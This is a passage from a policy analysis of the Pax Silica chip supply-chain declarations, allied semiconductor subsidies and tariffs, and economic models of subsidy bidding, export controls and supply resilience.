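The declaration refers to subsidies only once, when the signatories say they want to deepen their partnership through "shared efforts" on investment security, infrastructure and "incentives". It doesn't define "incentives", which could mean paying for projects jointly or agreeing which country should pay for which plant. A longer passage deals with overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the home price), and the signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. They presumably had China in mind but did not name it,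 and the wording doesn't stop one member from making the same complaint about another member's subsidised fabs.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the second declaration on 15 November 2026: the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today published the full text and the State Department's announcement. The declaration mostly defines terms. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors who acquired them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor".

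A toolmaker could not tell from these definitions whether a particular scanner counts as sensitive. The definitions could still be of some use, because governments need to agree on what they are protecting before they can align their control lists or their screening of foreign investors.

The American texts of this period use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the Trump administration adopted the term under an executive order of September 2026. According to a footnote to the declaration, some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence, and the term does not imply a particular level of capability.

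In the declaration itself, the ten governments resolve only to set up working groups. The five topics come from the State Department's announcement, which still describes the groups as "proposed":

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- the use of SI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

The delegates discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so the first results might come around May 2027. No group's title mentions subsidies or export controls, but the group on supply chain cooperation could address either.

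China's foreign ministry objected the next day to "exclusive groupings", as Tseng reports. But the new restriction on China that month came from a US Commerce Department rule on rented computing, which appeared at almost the same time as the declaration. The rule applies to data centres in Singapore and the Emirates whether or not their governments have signed anything. Their signatures may make it easier to enforce, because American officials will need local help to find out who is renting the chips. The Emirates' help matters most, because a US-UAE campus in Abu Dhabi is to have 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

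### Who belongs, and where Taiwan stands

Paraguay became the 26th signatory of the original declaration in October 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”* (2026) lists the signatories other than Paraguay and the United States: Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. France and Canada are not on the list, although the EU's signature covers France indirectly.

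Taiwan is the most important non-signatory. In January 2026 it signed a joint statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles. It attended the June summit in Washington as a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, had said in December that Taiwan might sign later if the two sides agreed on the text, according to Lin's *Lai* (2026). Almost none of the members has formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, which may explain the caution.

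Taiwan loses little by not signing, since a signature would not guarantee it subsidies, market access or protection. Its more specific commitments are in a separate agreement with Washington on investment and tariffs. The Netherlands, which hosts ASML, has signed the first declaration but not the second. The San Francisco text, which was supposed to turn the group's principles into a working partnership, therefore lacks both the Netherlands and Taiwan, the home of TSMC.

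### The fund

In March 2026 the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress" to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund. The money would go to minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing that support chip supply chains, according to the announcement quoted by LatestLY. Even if Congress provided the full amount, it would cover only about 2% of a $12 billion fab, so the fund makes more sense as a way to pay for mines, refineries and ports.

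Helberg hopes to attract far more from investors. SoftBank of Japan, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala would join a consortium with as much as $1 trillion in assets under management, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). Another version of the Bloomberg report, Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*, describes the $1 trillion as commitments the United States would seek. Commitments could be far smaller than assets under management, since an investor managing $300 billion might put $1 billion of it into such projects, or nothing.

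By mid-November it was still unclear whether the public money existed. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) searched federal records and could not determine how much Congress had appropriated or the State Department had spent. The department is a little further along with a related scheme. In August it invited bids for a system, worth up to $50 million, to verify cargo in Panama, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. Cargo checks could help catch smuggled chips, so this small project may do more for export controls than the fund would.

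### Critics and defenders of Pax Silica

*Pax Silica*, a paper the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute wrote before the EU signed, makes the most developed criticism of the declaration. It describes the declaration as a political message that neither creates nor removes any policy instrument, and argues that the US is dividing countries into allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who may buy it on American terms. French critics went further and called the pact colonisation. The EU joined anyway, only two weeks after unveiling a plan to depend less on foreign technology, as The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* points out.

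Elcano was right about the declaration's legal weight, but its account of the membership is now out of date. It said India was excluded because it lacked frontier capabilities, and it expected the group to stay focused on countries that had them. India has since joined, along with El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Paraguay. The opposite criticism, that a group this varied will struggle to agree on anything precise about advanced chips, now seems stronger. The San Francisco Declaration's smaller membership may be a response to that problem.

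Helberg defended Pax Silica's looseness to the Indian news agency IANS, saying that it is flexible and "a two-way street", and that he wants "tangible projects" (*AI security*, 2026). His examples were the Panama scheme, a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) describes the zone as a planned 4,000-acre site north of Manila and the centrepiece of an attempt to take control of AI's raw materials away from China.

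Helberg has a point about flexibility, because a binding treaty with subsidy limits would have taken years and attracted far fewer governments. But his examples have little to do with making advanced chips. Bean, in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, expects the initiative to disappoint unless governments add to it. The results after twelve months support that view, though that is a short time in chipmaking.

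### The subsidy laws

Governments spend far more under their own laws. The amounts in the table are hard to compare because some are public grants, others include private investment or loans, and the tax credits have no fixed total.

| Law or programme | Amount | Instrument | Main conditions | Share for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CHIPS Act (2022) | $52.7bn, including $39bn for factories | Grants and loans, later also equity stakes | Limits on expansion in China for ten years; repayment after a breach | None reserved; officials planned about $28bn for leading-edge chips |
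| US investment tax credit | No ceiling | 35% of qualifying investment | Construction begins by the end of 2026; repayment after expansion in China | None reserved |
| EU Chips Act (2023) | €43bn by 2030, public and private | Mostly national grants, with EU approval | Plant is the first of its kind in Europe; priority orders in a crisis | None reserved |
| Japan (2024 plan) | Over ¥10tn by fiscal 2030 (then about $65bn), for chips and AI | Grants, equity, loan guarantees | At least ten years of production for fabs that receive grants | Not stated separately |
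| South Korea | No ceiling | Tax credit of 20%, or 30% for small firms | Investment in designated strategic technologies | None reserved |
| Taiwan | No ceiling | Tax credit of 25% of research spending and 5% of new machinery | High minimum spending on research; minimum effective tax rate | None reserved |
| India (2021 programme) | ₹760bn (then about $10bn) | Up to half of project cost from the central government | Approval of each project; states usually add more | First fab will make older chips |

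The **CHIPS Act** has the most detailed rules about production abroad. For ten years, a company that accepts a grant may not expand the capacity of an advanced fab in China by more than 5%, or that of an existing fab for older chips by more than 10%. It can build a new Chinese fab for older chips only if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in China. The same restrictions cover Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department can demand the whole grant back if the company breaks these rules, and a separate clause lets it recover the money if the company does certain joint research with a Chinese organisation.

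These conditions make it more expensive for four named countries, including China, to attract chipmakers with subsidies. Samsung, for example, has large memory fabs in China. Once it takes an American grant, a Chinese province that offers it a subsidy to expand there would also have to compensate it for losing that grant. A recipient could still expand in Malaysia, the Emirates or an allied country without repaying anything.

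The tax credit matters more for large projects because it has no ceiling. Congress set it at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025, for plants that enter service from 2026. If all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion, compared with $5 billion at the old rate. Companies must begin construction by the end of 2026, which encourages them to break ground early even if they install the machines much later. A company can lose the whole credit if it substantially expands its chip capacity in China within ten years.

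Washington has already given up some of its rights to repayment. Under the Biden administration, companies with grants above $150 million had to share part of their profits if a project did much better than forecast. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for the company's remaining grants. It also cancelled the repayment and profit-sharing clauses on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. Taxpayers may profit from the shares, but other recipients have learned that the conditions are negotiable.

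The administration has continued to ask for equity in smaller deals. The fusion company Helion is in line for up to $175 million, and the government would take a minority stake, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). UA.News' *Helion receives $175 million for semiconductors and another $50 million in investment* reports that the money comes from the CHIPS Act. Helion wants to make power electronics for fusion plants, a useful product but one only distantly related to AI chips.

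The **EU Chips Act**, which relies on member states for most of its money, aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10% to 20% by 2030. Elcano considers the act a limited success because national governments have pursued separate projects. Germany, for instance, offered Intel around €10 billion for a fab that Intel later cancelled. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a successor, the Chips Act 2.0, to make supply chains more resilient, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can become law.

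**Japan** pays part of the cost of building a fab and expects it to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output when chips are scarce. The second condition is an unusually direct way to secure supply. American grants set stricter limits on expansion in China, while Japanese grants do more to keep the subsidised plant running.

**South Korea** supports chipmakers mainly through tax credits, infrastructure and help with permits, so its headline figures are mostly private money. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion* reports that a 2021 programme combined state support with 510 trillion won ($380 billion) of private investment. In July 2026 companies pledged another 800 trillion won for a new cluster in the south-west. Comparing these sums with the $39 billion in American grants would greatly overstate Korea's subsidies.

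**Taiwan** gives tax credits for research and new machinery rather than buildings, and a company can use them to cancel at most half of its income tax for the year. This suits a country that already has fabs and wants the next process node developed at home. **India** has to offer more because it is starting with very little. The central government can pay half of a project's cost, and state governments often add another fifth or more. India is far from making AI processors, but subsidies this large could plausibly draw packaging and older-chip production away from other allies.

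### Tariffs as a substitute for grants

A government can also attract factories by taxing imports and exempting companies that build locally. This requires no grants, since customers and foreign suppliers bear the cost of the tax. The United States has started to do this under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that allows the president to restrict imports for national security reasons.

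The first chip tariff, set at 25%, took effect on 15 January 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, it covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and has seven exceptions. The exception for American data centres exempts most of the trade in AI chips. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that importers paid little of the duty on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026.

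The tariff does apply to chips that enter the country only to leave again. The H200s that Nvidia may sell to China must first be tested in the United States, and importers cannot reclaim the duty when they re-export them, according to EY (2026). This gives the government the 25% share of Chinese H200 sales that Trump had demanded in December. The arrangement probably brings in little revenue, since Nvidia has halted those shipments.

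The US government had still not announced its broader semiconductor tariff on 26 November, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. The White House proclamation of January describes this tariff as a second phase, to follow trade negotiations, with a "significant" rate on semiconductors generally and lower rates for companies that invest in American production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeated the plan in September, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. A narrower tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers, was due to start on 4 December at 15%, also with exemptions for chip companies that have American investments, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*.

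The data-centre exception may not last. The Commerce Department was due to report to the president on it by 1 July, but had not published a report by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, estimated that ending the exception would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and that about $450 billion of planned data-centre capacity would be cancelled, delayed or moved abroad. The group has an obvious interest in a high estimate, but the direction of the effect is easy to believe. The tariff is meant to bring fabs to the United States, but applying it to servers would make a data centre in Texas more expensive than the same one in Abu Dhabi, which could push computing abroad.

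### The memorandum with Taiwan

The memorandum that the United States and Taiwan signed in January 2026 is the clearest example of trading investment in factories for lower tariffs. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit for companies investing in the United States, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). In return, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15% and promised preferential treatment under any future chip tariff.

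That treatment depends on how much a company builds. The U.S. Department of Commerce set out the first part of the formula in a fact sheet, and the law firm Baker McKenzie summarises the rest. For example, a company might be building an Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month.

1. During construction it may import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of Section 232 duty, or 50,000 wafers a month.
2. After the fab is complete, the quota falls to 1.5 times its American output. At full production that would be 30,000 wafers.
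3. Imports above the quota pay a preferential rate. Taiwan's cabinet puts the maximum at 15%, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

The drop from 50,000 to 30,000 gives the company a reason to have another fab under construction when the first one opens. The formula also allows a lot of production in Taiwan. If the company used its full quota after completion, it could supply three wafers duty-free from Taiwan for every two made in Arizona.

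The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the memorandum with TSMC's decision in July to raise its planned American investment to $265 billion. The memorandum explains at most the last $100 billion, because TSMC had announced the first $165 billion by March 2025, ten months before the memorandum. TSMC also had good commercial reasons to expand, because orders far exceeded supply.

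The value of the relief is also uncertain because Taiwanese chipmakers ship mainly to assembly plants, and their customers usually decide how to handle any tariff on the finished product, the chipmakers told UDN. TSMC would benefit directly if it sold chips straight into the United States, but when a Mexican factory puts the chips into servers, the benefit depends on whether the broad tariff covers servers and how customs officials trace what is inside them. In January Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the final rates and quotas had not been settled, according to Focus Taiwan. The quota formula cannot have much effect until the United States sets a general rate.

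Other allies have similar promises. The EU obtained a 15% ceiling on chip tariffs in 2025, and South Korea obtained terms no worse than those of any competitor with at least as much chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. These clauses limit how far Washington can use tariff rates to make allies compete with one another, but they don't limit how much each government may pay a company to build a fab.

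### Do any of the texts limit subsidies between allies?

Neither Pax Silica declaration limits subsidy bidding, and neither do the American, Japanese, Korean, Taiwanese and Indian subsidy laws. The CHIPS Act encourages bidding inside the United States, because a company can qualify for a grant only if a state or local government has also offered it an incentive. Congress wanted local governments to share the cost. But a company that needs an offer from Ohio to get federal money for a project there, for example, can also show that offer to Texas to seek a better one.

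The EU's ordinary state aid rules do set a binding limit on chip subsidies. A member state needs the Commission's approval for a large subsidy, and the Commission usually allows no more than the project's funding gap. If a fab in Dresden would lose €2 billion over its life, in today's money, without help, Germany could pay about €2 billion but could not offer €4 billion just to outbid France. The rules haven't stopped governments from competing for the same plants, as Elcano complains, and they don't bind the United States or Japan.

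At the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum that began in 2021, ministers said they wanted to avoid a subsidy race in chips. In December 2022 they agreed to tell each other about their public support for the industry. If, for example, a company told Berlin that Arizona had offered $5 billion, German officials could ask their American counterparts whether it was true. That information alone might have saved both sides some money.

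The US-EU arrangement on chip subsidies set no maximum subsidy and no penalty. Six months later, Germany raised its offer to Intel by about €3 billion. The increase doesn't prove a breach, because building costs had risen and Intel had enlarged the project. Ministers extended the arrangement for three years in Leuven in April 2024, so it may formally remain in force until 2027. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council has not met since, and the Trump administration has dealt with the EU through tariff negotiations instead.

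World Trade Organization rules go further in principle. They ban subsidies tied to exports or to the use of domestic parts, and they let governments challenge other subsidies that harm their industries. But the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing. Importing countries may also impose their own duties on subsidised goods. The United States, the EU and Japan did this in the 2000s to the Korean memory maker Hynix, now SK Hynix, after its creditors rescued it with government support. Hynix still survived and became the leading supplier of high-bandwidth memory.

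On 25 November 2026, ten days after South Korea and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Trade Representative published findings against Korea's subsidies for its chipmakers. It argued that the subsidies add more capacity than the market would build, and proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods, or 25% in some circumstances. The proposal is part of an investigation of 14 economies. Companies and governments can comment until 5 January, and the final decision is due by 11 March, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

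The complaint about overcapacity is hard to reconcile with the present memory shortage. The office replies that a glut could come as soon as the new fabs open. That is possible, since memory makers have overbuilt before. Its worry about so much memory production in South Korea is more convincing, because an earthquake or a blockade could interrupt supply no matter how friendly the Korean government is.

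The proposed tariff is an odd way to limit chip subsidies. Mint reports that chips and servers are exempt, and that Samsung and SK Hynix would pay no additional duties on them. The cost would fall on other Korean exporters, which did not receive the chip subsidies. The higher rate of 25% would apply if the Trade Representative judged that Korea's existing commitments, which include a promise to invest $350 billion in the United States, were unsatisfactory. Korea could therefore make the higher rate less likely by investing more in American projects, without changing its own chip subsidies.

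## Economic theory: when bidding for factories moves them

Governments that bid for a fab with subsidies can move it to another country or merely raise what taxpayers pay for it. A simple model shows which outcome to expect and when an export control can substitute for a subsidy.

### A worked example

Slattery (2023), in *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, treats a contest for a factory as an ascending auction. The company tells each government what the others have offered, and the bidding stops when only one government is still willing to raise its offer. In 2008, for example, Volkswagen chose Tennessee, which gave it over $550 million, after Alabama offered at least $400 million. The largest subsidy does not always win, because the company also considers how profitable each site would be without a subsidy. The winning government pays just enough to beat the runner-up, and this may be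 much less than the factory is worth to that government.

The same reasoning applies to a chip fab, as this example with invented figures shows. A company plans one fab, which would cost $30 billion in ally A, $27 billion in ally B and $32 billion in country C, which is outside the allied group. A and B would each gain $5 billion from hosting the fab, in jobs, tax revenue and secure supply. Each would still gain $4 billion if the other hosted it, since an ally's fab provides most of the same security. C values the fab at $11 billion, perhaps because it hopes to learn the technology. If C gets the fab, A and B gain nothing.

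The company picks the site with the lowest cost after subsidy. Each government will pay at most the difference between what it gains as host and what it gains if the fab goes elsewhere.

| Situation | Runner-up's best offer (cost after subsidy) | Host | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C cannot bid; A and B count each other's fabs | A: 30 − 1 = $29bn | B | None |
| C cannot bid; A and B count only their own fabs | A: 30 − 5 = $25bn | B | About $2bn |
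| C bids; B responds alone | B: 27 − 5 = $22bn | C | About $10bn |
| C bids; A and B pool their money | C: 32 − 11 = $21bn | B | About $6bn |

If A counts the benefit of a fab in B, it gains only $1 billion by winning the fab, so it will offer no more than that. This lowers the company's cost in A to $29 billion, but B is still cheaper without a subsidy. If A ignores the benefit of a fab in B, it will bid up to $5 billion, and B has to pay about $2 billion to match. The fab goes to B either way. The allies' rivalry does not harm security, but it transfers about $2 billion from B's taxpayers to the company.

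Once C enters the bidding, the fab goes to C instead of B. B will pay up to $5 billion, which brings the company's cost there down to $22 billion, and C can beat that with slightly more than $10 billion. B's ally A would lose $4 billion if the fab left B, but that loss affects the bidding only if A contributes to B's offer.

Together, A and B gain $9 billion from a fab in B, so they can outbid C by paying about $6 billion. B can contribute at most $5 billion without ending up worse off, so A has to pay at least $1 billion towards a fab in another country. A's finance minister may find that hard to defend, and each ally has a reason to wait for the other to pay more. The Pax Silica declaration does not specify how members would split such a cost.

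Export controls are a cheaper solution. If C can't buy the machines, it can't bid, and B keeps the fab for at most $2 billion. The toolmakers don't necessarily lose from this decision, because B's fab needs much the same machines, but they do lose sales if C would have built extra fabs that nobody else will now build.

A control can therefore limit the race to allies, who may still overpay one another's companies. A control also helps if it only raises the cost of C's fab, for instance by forcing C to use older machines with lower yields. Once C's cost rises above $33 billion, B can keep the fab on its own. At $35 billion, B needs only $3 billion to beat C.

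### The assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that C cannot replace what the control withholds. This is true of the newest process nodes, but much less so of older nodes, packaging and server assembly, or of data centres once Washington has approved the chips. Where the control does not bind, the result is a bidding war with C.

The outcome also depends on how much C values the fab. If C valued it at less than $10 billion, B could keep it without help. Between $10 billion and $14 billion, the allies would have to pool their money to keep it there. Above $14 billion, C would outbid their joint offer, and only a control would keep the fab in B. A very rich or determined outside bidder therefore strengthens the case for using controls rather than subsidies.

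The allies also have to gain something from each other's fabs, but not as much as the example assumes. With these costs, a $2 billion benefit from the other's fab is enough to reduce B's subsidy to zero. The cost gap between A and B also helps keep the subsidy down. If the fab cost $27 billion in both countries, allies who counted only their own fabs would bid away the full $5 billion. Subsidy races between allies are therefore most expensive when their costs are most similar.

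The example assumes that costs are public knowledge, which they rarely are. If A counts only its own fabs and the company persuades B that the fab would cost $28 billion in A, rather than the true $30 billion, B will pay about $4 billion when $2 billion would have been enough. The example also considers only one fab at one moment. Real siting decisions also depend on customers, water, power and the company's existing plants.

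Finally, a security threat could make the allies bid more than a fab is worth to them. Suppose a fab in C would do $3 billion of damage to B's security. B would then pay up to $8 billion to keep it out of C. B could win on its own by bidding about $6 billion, which is $1 billion more than it would gain from hosting the fab. Paying would be rational, but the company would profit from B's fear, so it would have good reason to make an offer from C look serious.

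### Does bidding put factories in better places?

Economists have a respectable argument that bidding can send a plant where it does the most good, because the government that offers the most may be the one that would benefit most from the plant. *Subsidy Bidding Wars and the Structure of Multi-Plant Firms* (Lapointe and Morand, 2019) reports that earlier models reached this conclusion.

Slattery gives an example with two American states. One values a plant at $80 million, and the company would earn $50 million there. The other values it at $100 million, but the company would earn only $40 million. Without subsidies, the company chooses the first state, and the total benefit is $130 million. If the states bid, it chooses the second for a subsidy of just over $90 million, and the total rises to $140 million. But the company gets more than $130 million of that, which leaves the winning state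 with less than $10 million.

*Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) finds a similar pattern in American subsidy deals. It estimates that competition raised total welfare by less than 5% compared with a ban on subsidies, and that companies captured all the gains. The estimate covers competition between American states, which do not have to worry that a fab in another state will strengthen a military rival.

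In the invented example, bidding puts the fab in the wrong place. A fab in B brings governments $9 billion of benefits and costs $27 billion, while one in C brings $11 billion and costs $32 billion. B is the better site by $3 billion, but C wins if B bids alone, because nobody bids on A's behalf. The case against C is even stronger if part of its $11 billion is military advantage over the allies, which doesn't benefit the world as a whole.

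### Subsidies that capture profits

Besides competing for a plant, governments may want to help their own company take business from a foreign one. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed how the gain from such a subsidy can exceed its cost. Their work became a foundation of strategic trade theory.

In their basic model, two companies in different countries make the same product and sell it in a third country. Each chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. Because there are only two sellers, the price stays above the cost of production. One government announces a subsidy before the companies choose. Its own company then produces more, the foreign company produces less because the market has less room, and some of the foreign company's profit moves to the subsidising country.

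A hypothetical example with memory chips shows the size of these effects. The price is $12 above production cost when sales are close to zero, and it falls by $1 for every million chips sold. A country's gain is its company's profit minus the subsidy its government pays.

| | Output (million chips), home / foreign | Home country's gain | Foreign country's gain | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
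| No subsidies | 4 / 4 | $16m | $16m | $32m |
| Home subsidy of $3 a chip | 6 / 3 | $18m | $9m | $40.5m |
| Both subsidise at $2.40 a chip | 4.8 / 4.8 | $11.5m | $11.5m | $46.1m |

If only the home country subsidises, its best choice is $3 a chip, which leaves it $2 million better off. The foreign government has the same incentive. When each government chooses its best response to the other, each country ends up with $11.5 million, less than the $16 million it had without subsidies. Brander and Spencer found the same pattern in their general model, where each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, but the two exporting countries would do better if both stopped.

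The buyers gain more than the exporters lose, because two companies produce too little without subsidies. The effect on each country therefore depends heavily on who the buyers are. If Seoul and Washington both subsidised high-bandwidth memory, for example, the American treasury would pay for some of the subsidies, but the American chip designers that buy most of the memory would get it more cheaply, so the money would not all be wasted.

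The argument works less well for a foreign-owned fab. If Arizona attracts a TSMC plant, the extra profit goes to TSMC's shareholders, wherever they live. The United States may still gain jobs, skills and security, but it does not capture the industry's profits as in the model. The argument also does not justify subsidising ASML's exports of EUV machines, because ASML has no rival to take sales from.

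The result also depends on whether companies compete by setting quantities or prices. If they set prices, a subsidy can start a price war that destroys the profits the government hoped to capture. Chipmakers commit to capacity years before they sell the chips, so it is reasonable to model them as competing over quantities. That model fits less well in a glut, when companies cut prices to fill fabs they have already built.

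### Suppliers, skills and learning

A subsidy that looks wasteful for one fab may make sense for a series of them. A new fab attracts suppliers of chemicals and spare parts, and it trains workers whom other companies can later hire. Suppose a fab costs $27 billion in B and $30 billion in A, but each new fab in A lowers the cost of the next one there by $2 billion. If B does not respond, A has to pay $3 billion to attract the first fab and $1 billion to attract the second. The third costs $26 billion in A, so it needs no subsidy. Without this clustering, A would have to pay $3 billion for every fab.

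Clustering also protects the places that are already ahead. A company that leaves Taiwan gives up a dense network of suppliers and engineers, so a modest subsidy may not persuade it to move. Governments can easily waste money by offering too little to start a cluster, or by competing with allies so that each attracts one or two fabs and none reaches the size at which costs begin to fall. A single huge cluster might be the most efficient outcome, but it would recreate the dependence on one place that the allies are trying to reduce.

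Learning by doing means that a company's costs fall as its total past output grows. In chipmaking this happens largely because engineers find the causes of defects and raise the yield. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling of past output, a chip that cost $100 at first would cost about $51 after three doublings. A newcomer three doublings behind would have costs almost twice the leader's. Economists have estimated learning rates for chips, and the case for subsidies depends heavily on how high those rates are.

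The case for a subsidy depends even more on who benefits from the learning. If the company keeps all the benefit, it has good reason to accept early losses itself, and a subsidy may replace money it would have spent anyway. If engineers take what they have learned to other local companies, the host country gains something the company won't pay for, so a subsidy is easier to justify. If knowledge spreads between allies, each may prefer that another pays, and they could spend too little in total. A company that has already learned a process in Taiwan can also send engineers to Arizona, so a new site need not start from nothing.

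Export controls have two opposing effects on how fast Chinese fabs learn. Losing access to the best machines lowers the fabs' yields and slows their progress. But a ban on foreign AI chips gives them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the extra output helps them learn. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

### Paying for a second source

*Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) examines whether governments should subsidise back-up suppliers in several countries or encourage companies to buy from safer suppliers at home. In the paper's model, companies need a critical input whose supply may fail.

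A calculation with invented risks shows why a second foreign source can be better than a domestic one. If two foreign plants each have a 5% chance of shutting down in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both shut down is 0.25%. A single domestic plant with a 2% risk is eight times as likely to leave its customers without supply. The advantage disappears if one event would stop both plants, as a blockade could if both were in Taiwan.

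A company that pays for a back-up supplier mainly to protect its own profit may spend too little, because it ignores the benefit to customers who can still buy during a shortage. It may also spend too much, because it hopes to take sales from competitors who have run out. Grossman and colleagues found that the best policy depends on how demand responds to price. In one standard case, the best available policy is to subsidize diversification rather than promote reshoring or offshoring. If buyers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, companies may already spend too much on resilience, and governments generally need two policy instruments to correct the supply chain.

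The standard case supports the allies' general aim better than it supports their subsidy laws. A diversification subsidy would reward a second source in Japan, Germany or Arizona, provided its risks were separate from Taiwan's, but the CHIPS Act pays only for plants in the United States. There may be good reasons for that, such as military supply in wartime, but the model does not include them. It also assumes that disruptions are accidental. A government considering a blockade of Taiwan may take into account how much damage it would do, so spreading fabs around the world could change the likelihood of a blockade as well as the damage it would cause.

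### Dependence on an ally

Countries may build duplicate factories because they fear pressure from a more powerful partner. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a dominant country that can threaten to cut others off from goods or services it controls. The threat works because large scale and specialisation make other suppliers poor substitutes. Smaller countries can protect themselves by developing alternatives, but they give up some of the gains from trade. If they all do this without coordination, they fragment the world economy more than their security requires.

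The paper is about dominant and smaller countries in general, and its main application is finance, but it suggests a risk in the MATCH Act. If Washington threatens to withhold American components unless the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls, the threat may work at first, but it would also give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to replace those components and their governments a reason to fund the work. The allies would spend money to depend less on one another without reducing their dependence on Taiwan.

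In a related paper, Clayton and colleagues compare coercing companies with coercing governments. Pressure on a company is effective when the company loses less by obeying than the dominant country gains. Pressure on a government gives up part of that advantage but can reach companies over which the dominant country has little direct power. Washington could press ASML directly, since ASML would probably give up its Chinese sales before it gave up American technology. Pressure on The Hague would be more useful for reaching Dutch suppliers that hardly depend on the United States.

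Clayton and colleagues also find that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an entire input, so modest diversification could bring a lot of security. A textbook formula illustrates this. If buyers can substitute moderately between suppliers (an elasticity of 2), losing suppliers with a share *s* of the market multiplies the cost of the input by 1/(1 − *s*). Cutting that share from 90% to 80% reduces the cost increase from tenfold to fivefold, while cutting it from 50% to 40% reduces the increase only from twofold to 1.7-fold.

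Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The allies worry about a blockade of Taiwan, not coercion by Taiwan, but the same formula applies to either kind of cut-off. It suggests that the first few fabs elsewhere are worth far more than later ones, and that the allies could stop well short of self-sufficiency. However, the formula understates the short-run harm of a cut-off because it assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices.

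### Compute havens

Some governments might attract AI companies with weak rules as well as cheap power or subsidies. In the bidding model, lax regulation works like a subsidy that requires no public spending. A developer that wanted to avoid safety tests or customer checks could move its computing to such a country, much as companies move profits to tax havens. Other governments might then weaken their own rules to stop developers from leaving.

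Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a country a "compute haven" and doubts that the chip-producing states would tolerate one, because they would have no reason to supply chips to a country that undercut their security, regulation and competitiveness. They could refuse because the supply chain runs through so few places, all of them allied. A haven could not rely on a stockpile for long either, since new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield proposes to formalise the producers' power to withhold chips in a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their oversight of AI.

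The argument is persuasive about what chip-producing states could do, but it is less certain that they would do it. Nvidia profits from every sale, a host government may offer investment or diplomatic support in return, and officials in Washington may care more about keeping Chinese suppliers out of a market than about that market's safety rules. Washington has already dropped one worldwide limit on chip exports, the AI Diffusion rule. Because American rules apply to chips made in Taiwan, Washington can block a haven on its own, but its allies would find it hard to block one that Washington approved.

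Belfield assumes that the chip-producing states will regulate AI themselves and will want to stop others from undercutting their rules. If one of the producers had the weakest rules, refusing chips to other countries would not solve the problem. The argument also applies better to hosts with lax controls than to hosts with generous incentives. Producers would have no security reason to refuse chips to a country that offers cheap electricity and guards its chips carefully, even if it draws investment away from Texas.

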